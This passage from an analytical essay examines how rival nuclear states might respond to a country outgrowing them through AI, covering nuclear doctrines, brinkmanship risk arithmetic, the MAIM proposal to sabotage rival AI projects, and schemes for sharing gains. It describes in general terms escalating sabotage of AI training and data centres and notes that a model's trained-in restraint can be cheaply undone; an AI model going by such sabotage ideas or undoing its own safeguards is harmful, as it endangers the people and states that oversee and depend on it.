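Supporters of the controls point out that advanced chips help run military AI, including autonomous weapons, command systems and surveillance. Sullivan later argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that China has no meaningful separation between its civilian and military sectors, so civilian breakthroughs go straight to its armed forces. If he is right, slowing China's access to chips makes Beijing less likely to think it could win a quick war over Taiwan. It also reduces the chance of the kind of sudden shift in the military balance that tempts states into preventive war. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that even once AI became very powerful, the United States and China could "compete like hell" without fighting if they managed the rivalry through intensive diplomacy.

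The argument is serious, and four years without a war are at least consistent with it. Its weakness is that it depends on steady enforcement. Pham and Scholten accept that denial can gain time, but they think the United States has changed course too often to gain much, while still giving China strong reason to become independent.

Civilian and military technology are not separate, which is the best reason for the controls but also means that the United States cannot slow China's army without slowing China's economy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan described the measures as narrow and denied that they were a technology blockade. But he had already said that the lead should be as large as possible, a goal with no point at which the United States would be satisfied. Pham and Scholten recommend expiry dates and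 clear conditions for lifting controls. The rare-earth dispute eased because each government could see what the other wanted. By contrast, China could not end the chip controls by making concessions, because their stated purpose is to keep it behind.

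## Nuclear doctrines and the missing threshold for a rival's growth

A government that would risk nuclear war to stop another country from outgrowing it has good reason to say so publicly, because a threat can only deter countries that know about it. The natural place to say so is its nuclear doctrine, the official account of what its weapons are for and when it might use them. Russia, China, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea have all published such statements, and none includes a threat of nuclear war over another country's economic growth.

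### What nuclear states say they would use their weapons for

Russia gives the most detail. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), it lists five conditions that could lead it to use nuclear weapons:

- It has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them.
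- An enemy acts against facilities that Russia needs in order to retaliate.
- A conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
- Large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones cross the Russian border.

All five are hostile acts. Under the 2020 version, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Russia has therefore lowered its threshold, but only for attacks. The 2024 principles mention economic policy only as one of the ways Russia supports its own deterrent.

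Russia separately lists military risks that it wants its nuclear forces to counter, including missile defences, anti-satellite weapons, "strike systems in space" and attempts to cut off part of Russia by blocking vital transport routes. This list is more relevant to a rival's growth because another country could build some of these things in peacetime. Russia does not threaten to use nuclear weapons in response to these risks, but the list would cover an AI leader that put interceptors in orbit, though not one that only built factories.

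In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office repeated the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear first strike over growth, a missile shield or anything else short of a nuclear attack. In the same white paper, China vows to safeguard its "development interests", condemns countries that sever supply chains, and urges the United States to stop building global missile defences. It also says it will "resolutely counter" threats to its core interests, without specifying how. No treaty enforces the no-first-use promise, so China could abandon it. If it did so publicly, an AI leader would have at least some warning.

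Under a policy dating from 2018, the United States might use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies, which could include responding to a major non-nuclear attack on people, infrastructure or warning systems. The NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reproduces a summary of that policy, along with statements from the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March, Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, called the 2018 wording "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. He confirmed in August that it would stay the same, according to Liang (2026) in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. He also said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate".

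In the statement reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book, Britain reserves its nuclear weapons for defending itself or its NATO allies in an extreme emergency. It also promises not to threaten most non-nuclear states with them, but it may review that promise if emerging technologies could have an impact comparable to weapons of mass destruction. None of the six governments comes closer to treating a new technology as a nuclear matter. But Britain's concern is what a technology could do to it, so a faster-growing economy elsewhere would not be grounds for a review.

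France threatens unacceptable damage to any state that attacks its vital interests. A 2015 speech at Istres linked these to sovereignty, territory and population, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In his March statement, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) said that France had deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely, and he named no economic red line. He also announced an increase in the number of French warheads, partly because competitors' defences were improving.

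North Korea's 2022 law leaves the most room for interpretation. It assigns nuclear forces to defend the country's sovereignty, territory and "fundamental interests", according to a summary of KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). The law permits a nuclear strike if the country faces an actual or imminent attack with weapons of mass destruction, or an attack on its leaders, nuclear command or strategic sites, according to PIR Center's *North Korea’s New Nuclear Doctrine and concern in the international community* (2022). Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* also lists threats to the country's existence and the need to gain the upper hand in a war as grounds for a strike. If an attack endangers Kim Jong Un's control of the arsenal, a strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to Arms Control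 Today's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. A frightened government could describe almost anything as a threat to its existence. But when Kim presented the law, he described economic pressure as something to endure, saying he would keep his weapons even through 100 years of sanctions.

The omission of a rival's growth from these statements is only weak evidence that governments would tolerate it. Britain, France and the United States keep their doctrines vague on purpose, and no government has yet had to write a doctrine for a world where a rival's economy doubles every year.

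### Why an invasion marks a line and growth does not

Governments keep their red lines vague so that adversaries don't know exactly how far they can safely go. This is workable because everyone already knows which events matter most. France, for example, does not need to say that invading it would cross a red line.

Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people expect one another to recognise without having agreed on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon has no advantage over 11.40 except that each person expects the other to think of it.

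Schelling thought enemies limit wars in the same way. They can both observe a rule of "no poison gas" without discussing it, whereas "a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Rivers and borders work well as limits for the same reason. During the Korean War, the United States generally left air bases in China alone, although the two governments had no signed agreement about them.

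An invasion happens on a particular day, at a border both sides can identify, whereas growth is continuous, lawful and within the leader's own territory. Growth figures also arrive late, since the American government first estimates a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends. By then, an economy doubling every year would be about 15 per cent larger than the published figure, and one doubling every month would be nearly five times as large.

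A government could still set a numerical threshold for a rival's growth. The KGB's index of Soviet power had a critical threshold, but Moscow kept it secret, so the threshold could not have restrained Washington. Pakistan told outsiders that economic strangling might lead it to use nuclear weapons, but that warning covers harm another country inflicts on Pakistan, not a rival's own growth.

### How a leader could advance without crossing a line

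In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling also described how small steps can erode a limit that has no obvious edge. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then walks about a little without going any deeper. No single movement seems worth punishing, and soon the child is swimming and the parent is telling him not to go out of sight.

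An AI leader could advance in this way without intending to test anyone. Suppose it starts level with its rival and doubles its output every year, while the rival does not grow at all. The leader will be 99 times as large after about 80 months. The rival's share of their combined output falls most in the first month, by about 1.4 percentage points. After five years its share is 3 per cent, and it falls by only about a sixth of a point in the next month.

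No single month's output is worth a war. The largest monthly losses come at the start, when the rival has the least reason to believe that the growth will last. The rival's later threats are weaker, because the leader can repair damage faster and may have begun building defences. The rival would also have to explain why it could not accept the fiftieth month of growth after accepting the first 49.

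### Testing possible lines

The rival could try to draw a line somewhere along this path. To work as a focal point, the line would have to be clear enough for both sides to agree on whether the leader had crossed it, visible early enough for the rival to respond, and important enough to make a nuclear threat believable. The table includes an invasion, which meets all three tests, for comparison.

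| Possible line | Clarity | Visibility | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | High | Within hours | Survival |
| A share of world output | Low, because it depends on exchange rates | Months late | Low in itself |
| Output doubling within a year | Moderate | Only after most of the year | A warning of later danger |
| A number of interceptors in orbit | High at zero, low above it | Good in orbit, poor in factories | High |
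| A mass launched to orbit | Low, because any figure is arbitrary | Very good | Depends on the cargo |
| Exclusion from part of space | Fairly high | Good | Small at first, possibly very large later |
| An AI project | Low | Buildings visible, abilities mostly hidden | Possibly the highest |

The American and Chinese governments could disagree about which country had the larger share of output, because China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates but larger at purchasing power parity. Accounting can also change the figures. Ireland's official output rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had shifted assets there on paper.

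No large economy has ever doubled its output within one year, so a doubling that fast would stand out. But statisticians could confirm it only after the leader had finished it. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the next would be complete six months after the first.

Zero orbital interceptors is an excellent focal point for a threshold, and Russia has already objected to strike systems in space. That threshold may not last long, since the United States plans to begin flight tests of orbital interceptors in 2027. Above zero, the threshold depends on how many warheads the rival has and how many could get through. An economy ten times the rival's size could offset the rival's new missiles even if defence cost ten times as much as the missiles, but only the rival knows how much of its deterrent it could bear to lose.

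Governments can also create a focal point by agreement. Under the ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have 100 interceptor launchers at a single site. A limit of 110 would have been just as safe, but once both had accepted 100, either could recognise a violation.

**Mass in orbit** is easy to track because launches are easy to watch, but it counts a tonne of communications satellites the same as a tonne of interceptors. It would also become misleading once factories on the Moon could make their own parts, because the leader would then need to launch less from the Earth even as its power in space grew faster.

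Exclusion from space is the possible threshold most like a border. If the leader blocks a rival's spacecraft from landing at a site, both governments know it, and the rival can cite the Outer Space Treaty. The leader can also meet the rival's demand by letting the spacecraft land. But the leader can exclude a rival in small steps, such as by expanding a safety zone by a kilometre a year. A rival that was late to build rockets might also find the best sites full, even if no one had ever turned it away.

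Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI progress at the company had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access to a rival's AI project. It could photograph a new data centre and still not know whether the AI inside would be slightly better than the last model or give its owner a permanent lead. Governments also have no agreed definition of AGI to use as a threshold.

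If a threshold forms at all, it will probably concern something the leader does with its wealth, so the leader could, at least in principle, avoid crossing it without giving up growth. The best candidates are building interceptors and excluding rivals from space, and a leader could grow a great deal before doing either.

### How much risk a rival would run

A rival that wants to stop the leader can use brinkmanship short of deliberate nuclear war, for example by putting its missiles on alert or interfering with the leader's satellites. A simple calculation gives the highest risk of nuclear war it should accept.

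Let L be what the rival loses if the leader outgrows it, and C what it loses in a nuclear war. Making the threat creates a risk r of nuclear war. If war does not break out, the threat succeeds with probability q and the rival loses nothing. Otherwise the rival still loses L. Its expected loss is

rC + (1 − r)(1 − q)L

If the rival does nothing, it loses L for certain. The threat is therefore worth making only if

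r < qL / (C − (1 − q)L)

If L is a tenth of C and q is one half, the limit is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 per cent. If the threat were certain to succeed, the limit would be L/C, the same rule that applied to a government standing firm in Fearon's auction. The shares of C in the table are illustrative because nobody can measure them.

| What the rival believes it is losing | L as a share of C | Highest worthwhile risk if q is 10% | Highest worthwhile risk if q is 50% |
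|---|---|---|---|
| Its rank in the world | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Influence over most future resources | 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Much of its independence | 50% | 9% | 33% |
| Its survival | 90% | 47% | 82% |

How much risk of war a rival should accept depends mostly on what it thinks will happen after the leader has outgrown it. A government that expects only to lose status should risk hardly anything. One that expects the leader to disarm and replace it should accept a risk that would be irrational in any ordinary dispute, even though the leader's output could be the same in both cases. Reassurance could therefore help the leader a great deal. If the rival became convinced that it would lose influence but little of its independence, the highest risk worth taking at even odds would fall from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent.

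The chance of success, q, depends on what the rival demands. A leading state would resist an order to stop growing, because obeying would mean giving up almost everything it hoped to gain. Granting access to one part of the Moon would mean giving up much less, though pride and concern about precedent might still lead it to refuse. In its 2026 defence strategy, the United States promises that it "will never" be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, according to CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. An American president who gave in to even a modest nuclear threat would publicly break that promise.

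Small steps make the calculation harder to apply. Suppose the loss of a tenth of C is spread evenly over the 80 months. At even odds of success, one month's growth would justify a risk of only about 1 in 1,600. If the rival ran that risk every month, the total risk would be about 5 per cent, so in theory it could answer small steps with equally small threats. But no government can tell whether an alert carries a 1 in 1,600 or a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war. A rival with only crude threats would do better to treat all the future growth as a single issue and confront the leader once.

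Real governments may also accept more risk than this formula recommends. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant nuclear war, then even if the blockade was certain to work, a one-in-three risk was worth taking only if leaving the missiles in Cuba was at least a third as bad as that war. It is hard to believe he thought so. He may have chosen the blockade before he understood how dangerous it was, and a rival facing an AI leader could make the same mistake.

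### Two ways to read the missing line

On an optimistic reading, the leader could grow past every possible threshold without serious resistance. No published doctrine names a rival's growth as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and no single month of growth gives rivals a good occasion for a threat. The war in Ukraine suggests that nuclear states sometimes tolerate far worse than a rival's growth. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops entered its Kursk region in August 2024, or when Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers from its nuclear forces in June 2025.

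Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed in November 2026 that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). But he wrote that Russia had never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war because it had not needed to (the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, 2026, *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией*). The week before, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one.

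Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops entered its territory, so it might well tolerate the building of factories in another country. But Russia could fight Ukraine by conventional means, while a rival that an AI leader had outgrown would have no conventional way to recover its position. Russia's nuclear threats also helped to keep NATO's armies out of the war.

The pessimistic reading is that the rival has a limit but does not know where it is. Its government tolerates the decline because no single month's loss justifies a crisis. Then something forces it to consider the whole decline at once, perhaps a successful interceptor test, a spacecraft turned away from the Moon or a new head of government who is more pessimistic about the future. If it now believes that its survival is at stake, L jumps from 10 to 90 per cent of C. The leading state has become much stronger in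 the meantime, so q might have fallen from 50 to 10 per cent. The highest worthwhile risk still rises from about 5 per cent to 47, so the rival would be far more willing to make a threat even though the threat was far less likely to work.

The leader would have little warning. Years without opposition would fit both readings, and its officials would naturally assume the next step was as safe as the previous ones. Governments have made this mistake even when the line was obvious. In October 1950, China warned the United States through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Washington thought China was bluffing, and the troops crossed. China then attacked them, although it had no nuclear weapons and the United States did. An AI leader's rival might give no such warning, because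 it might not know until the last moment what it was prepared to fight over.

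## Proposals to threaten sabotage or share the gains

A rival that puts off deciding how much growth it can tolerate may have to decide in a crisis, when the AI leader is already far ahead. Two proposals would bring the decision forward. In one, rivals threaten to sabotage AI projects before anyone has a large lead. In the other, the leader guarantees its rivals part of the gains while they can still enforce the agreement.

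### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. The paper predicted that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, and would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. If each power could disable the others' projects, none could expect to win by racing ahead. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

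The threatened attacks escalate in steps. A rival would start by spying on the project and secretly disrupting the training of new models. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the leader a chance to back down and lets the rival find out whether milder measures are enough.

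Hendrycks's example of a trigger is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. A rival that acted at that point would be responding to AI development, long before the leader's growth made the rival negligible. One practical reason to act so early is that the most advanced AI depends on a fairly small number of huge data centres, whereas an industrial explosion would spread factories across a continent. In Sytsma's model, too, intervening against an intelligence explosion worked best while the gap was small. The demand is also easier to meet, because a government might agree to keep people in charge of AI research but would not agree to stop its economy growing.

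Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. An AI leader that only wanted to outgrow its rivals would reject that description, but a rival might sabotage its research anyway, because research meant for peaceful growth would look much the same from abroad as research meant for domination.

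### Whether a rival would know when to act

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Like economic growth, it can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. METR estimates that AI has already helped to double the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, and no government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage the company over it.

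David Abecassis raises another objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that fully automated research is a very late place to draw a line, because the step from there to a decisive weapon might be too quick for anyone to respond. He also finds the proposal circular. A rival would need inspections to know whether the leader had crossed the line, but the rival is supposed to win those inspections by threatening to respond if the leader crosses the line. Abecassis would rather draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. But that line would rule out much of what an AI leader needs to grow.

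Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, months or years separate automated research from superintelligence. They add that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a country would gain little by switching off the grid in peacetime, so even a vague threat is enough to deter it. A leading country close to superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to test a vague line.

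### Whether sabotage would stop the leader

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

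Delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is large. Suppose an AI project costs K, success would be worth V, and sabotage has a probability s of stopping the project for good. The leader should go ahead if

(1 − s)V > K

If success is worth 20 times the project's cost, the threat of sabotage will deter the leader only if sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue similarly in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to an attack, so it might as well try.

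The rival could strengthen the threat by promising further punishment, but that raises the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy since 2018 has left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American officials might expect them to. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

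Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They think AI projects are easier to disrupt than the critics believe, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Even sabotage that only slowed the leader would force it to spend money on protection. If the leader protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, rivals could take that as confirmation that it was hostile. That inference is dangerous for a leader that only wants to grow, since any government would want to protect its most valuable industry.

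In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM depends on several conditions all being met.

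A six-month delay could give China enough time to catch up, but it would do little for Russia, which has a much weaker AI industry and would have to keep repeating the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. MAIM therefore offers least to the nuclear states that an AI leader would outgrow most easily.

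### When states might attack

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic study of this danger. It analyses three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead a state to use force. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the framework's four main variables from a later version of the paper. The right-hand column applies them to a rival considering an attack on an AI leader.

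| Variable | What would make an attack more tempting |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The leader's gains look large, fast and permanent |
| How well an attack would work | The leader's AI depends on a few sites that are hard to replace |
| What an attack would cost | The rival expects little retaliation |
| Whether later conflict seems inevitable | The rival expects the leader to attack it or make extreme demands |

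Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely in absolute terms. The probability is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Outgrowing rivals assumes explosive growth, but the finding combines growth with military advantages, so it does not show that expecting growth alone would be enough to lead to war.

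They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. An AI leader whose growth depended on stopping technological diffusion, as in Davidson's scenario, would have a motive to attack whenever a rival came close to building comparable AI. A government could choose to outgrow its rivals because that seemed peaceful, and later decide it had to use force to stay ahead.

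In their October paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from engaging in "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite Burdette and Demelash for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They also expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

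A new power station would count as harmless under almost any description, but AI research might stop counting as harmless within months. Rendall and colleagues do not consider a country that has a huge economic lead but cannot disarm its rivals. Judging by their argument, rivals would probably tolerate such a country for as long as they believed their own deterrents would last.

### RAND's case for mutual restraint

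Mazarr draws a different lesson from the Cold War than supporters of MAIM. In his view, peace lasted because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, so a standing threat to strike first would undermine peace. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Under his proposal, Washington would make this promise formal policy, explain its intentions openly and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. It would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centres and the rest of society harder to damage.

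*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting AI. An attacker would have little reason to strike a country's AI if a single attack could not cripple it.

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney points out that a government that favoured MAIM might avoid the strongest cybersecurity and build its data centres in remote places, so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life. Following Mazarr would instead mean dispersing and protecting the data centres. If the leader did that while its rival still relied on the threat of sabotage, the rival would see that it was losing its last easy option.

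Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets the chance to dominate all at once. His plan also suits countries that can stay roughly level with each other. A rival that the leader had outgrown could not invest enough to keep up, and a promise to leave its AI programme alone would be worth little if that programme was already obsolete. The rival would want a stake in the leader's success, or some assurance about how the leader would use that success.

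### How a small share could still be a large gain

The engineer Eric Drexler argues for sharing the gains in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The title refers to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that when total wealth is about to grow enormously, a country gains far more from the growth than from taking a bigger share of it, and that it could lose everything by fighting for the bigger share.

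Suppose world output is 100, of which the leader produces 60 and its rival 40, and output then grows a hundredfold.

| Outcome | Leader's output | Rival's output |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 |
| The leader gets 99% | 9,900 (165 times today's) | 100 (2.5 times) |
| The leader gets 90% | 9,000 (150 times) | 1,000 (25 times) |

A leader that accepts 90 per cent instead of 99 gives up a little less than a seventh of a doubling, while its rival gains more than three. A government that values each doubling equally would therefore accept very little nuclear risk for the extra 9 per cent. Suppose a nuclear war would leave the leader with a tenth of today's output. Trying for 99 per cent would then make sense only if it added less than about 1.3 percentage points to the risk of war.

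That answer depends on how the leader values wealth. A leader that valued every extra unit of output equally, as a government with unlimited plans for space might, should accept up to about 9 percentage points of extra risk. The example also leaves out rank. The rival becomes 25 times as rich, but its share of world output falls from two fifths to a tenth, and a government that mainly wanted to remain a great power could see this as a defeat.

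### What the leader could offer

The leader would give up least by sharing space. One per cent of the Sun's output is about 190 billion times as much energy as the world uses now. The leader could set aside 1 per cent for each of the other eight nuclear states and keep 92 per cent. But if only nuclear states received a share, every other country would have a new reason to build a bomb, so the leader would probably have to include them too.

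Access to AI would help a rival sooner. The leader could let the rival use its systems remotely, or give it copies and the chips to run them. American policy is moving towards restricting such access, as with the November rule on remote access to chips. The leader could also limit its missile defences and promise to respect the rival's sovereignty.

| Offer | What the rival gains | How the leader could go back on it |
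|---|---|---|
| A share of space to claim later | Vast resources, eventually | Take them first |
| Remote access to AI | Faster growth | Switch it off |
| Copies of the AI and chips to run it | Growth the leader cannot switch off | Stop supplying newer versions |
| Limits on missile defence | A deterrent that still works | Build more interceptors |
| A pledge to respect sovereignty | Some reassurance | Break it |

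Copies of the AI are more reliable than remote access because the leader cannot take them back. But they would also speed up the spread of technology, so a leader determined to produce 99 per cent of world output could not share AI very generously.

### Why a stronger leader's word is hard to believe

Promises to share the gains face the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It separates the problem into two parts. The first is that growth makes any penalty for breaking a promise look small compared with the gains. The second is that the people in power, or their aims, may change, so even a sincere president could not guarantee the next one's intentions.

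The United States could not prove its peaceful intentions by spending a great deal of money, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too. An aggressive government would gain more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, since it planned to dominate everyone later. A public promise would be somewhat more credible, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that had outgrown everyone would depend less on foreign opinion. Patell and Guest still expect some damage to its reputation. A leading country that could prosper by outgrowing its rivals would have something to lose by becoming a tyrant instead.

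The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, so that the systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo this kind of training. Congress could also require a say before the country used force. One such bill, from 2014, would have covered combat operations lasting more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner.

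Verification would be harder than counting missiles. A rival would have to confirm that the leader's known AI systems could not or would not help to attack it, and that the leader had no secret ones. Inspections close enough to settle this might reveal how to build the systems. Even accurate findings would not be enough, because an AI restricted to civilian research could invent something with military uses. For example, a model developed to survey the ocean for minerals might also be very good at finding submarines.

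But the rival does not have to believe the leader completely. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one and whether the leader would use it to destroy the rival. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. Suppose losing its independence in this way would be 90 per cent as bad as nuclear war, and a nuclear threat has an even chance of stopping the leader. The rival should accept up to about a 6 per cent risk of war, by the earlier brinkmanship calculation. If the leader's assurances halved the probability the rival gives to being destroyed by a leader with such an advantage, that limit would fall to about 3 per cent. The assurances might also need to last only until the rival caught up or found another source of strength.

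### Guarantees that do not rely on goodwill

Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which the leader gives valuable assets to a third party in advance and forfeits them if it breaks its word. For example, the leader might keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. This arrangement could continue indefinitely, whereas a leader due to get its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then to break its word.

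A fixed deposit would soon become too small to be effective. If the leader put up assets worth 10 per cent of its annual output and its economy then doubled seven times, those assets would be worth less than 0.1 per cent of its output, so the deposit would have to grow with the economy. An aggressive leader might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same moment to stop the host from destroying the chips.

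Self-replicating machines would keep their value better. If the leader carried a rival's seed machines to the Moon at the start, the rival would keep its share of lunar industry for as long as both sides' machines doubled at the same rate. The leader might later be strong enough to seize the machines, but seizing property a rival had used for years would be an unmistakable attack. If the leader had instead promised a future share, it could delay and reinterpret the promise without openly breaking it.

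The rival's own nuclear weapons are the guarantee that depends least on the leader. To leave them effective, the leader would have to limit its interceptors and give up some ability to track submarines and mobile missiles. Patell and Guest consider "active shields", an idea from Drexler's earlier work, which are weapons built so that they can fire only in response to aggression. This would not solve the problem for missile defence, because interceptors already come close to this description and Soviet leaders feared them anyway. The leader would have to limit the number of interceptors it had, whatever constraints were built into their software.

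To give this guarantee, the leader would have to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack, including an accidental one. It would also have to trust the rival, since a state with a secure deterrent could accept its share and later threaten war to get more. A generous share would make that less likely, because the rival would have more to lose. In the example with a hundredfold rise in output, suppose a war would leave the rival with a tenth of its present output. The war would then wipe out between four and five doublings if the rival had 1 per cent of world output, and eight if it had 10 per cent.
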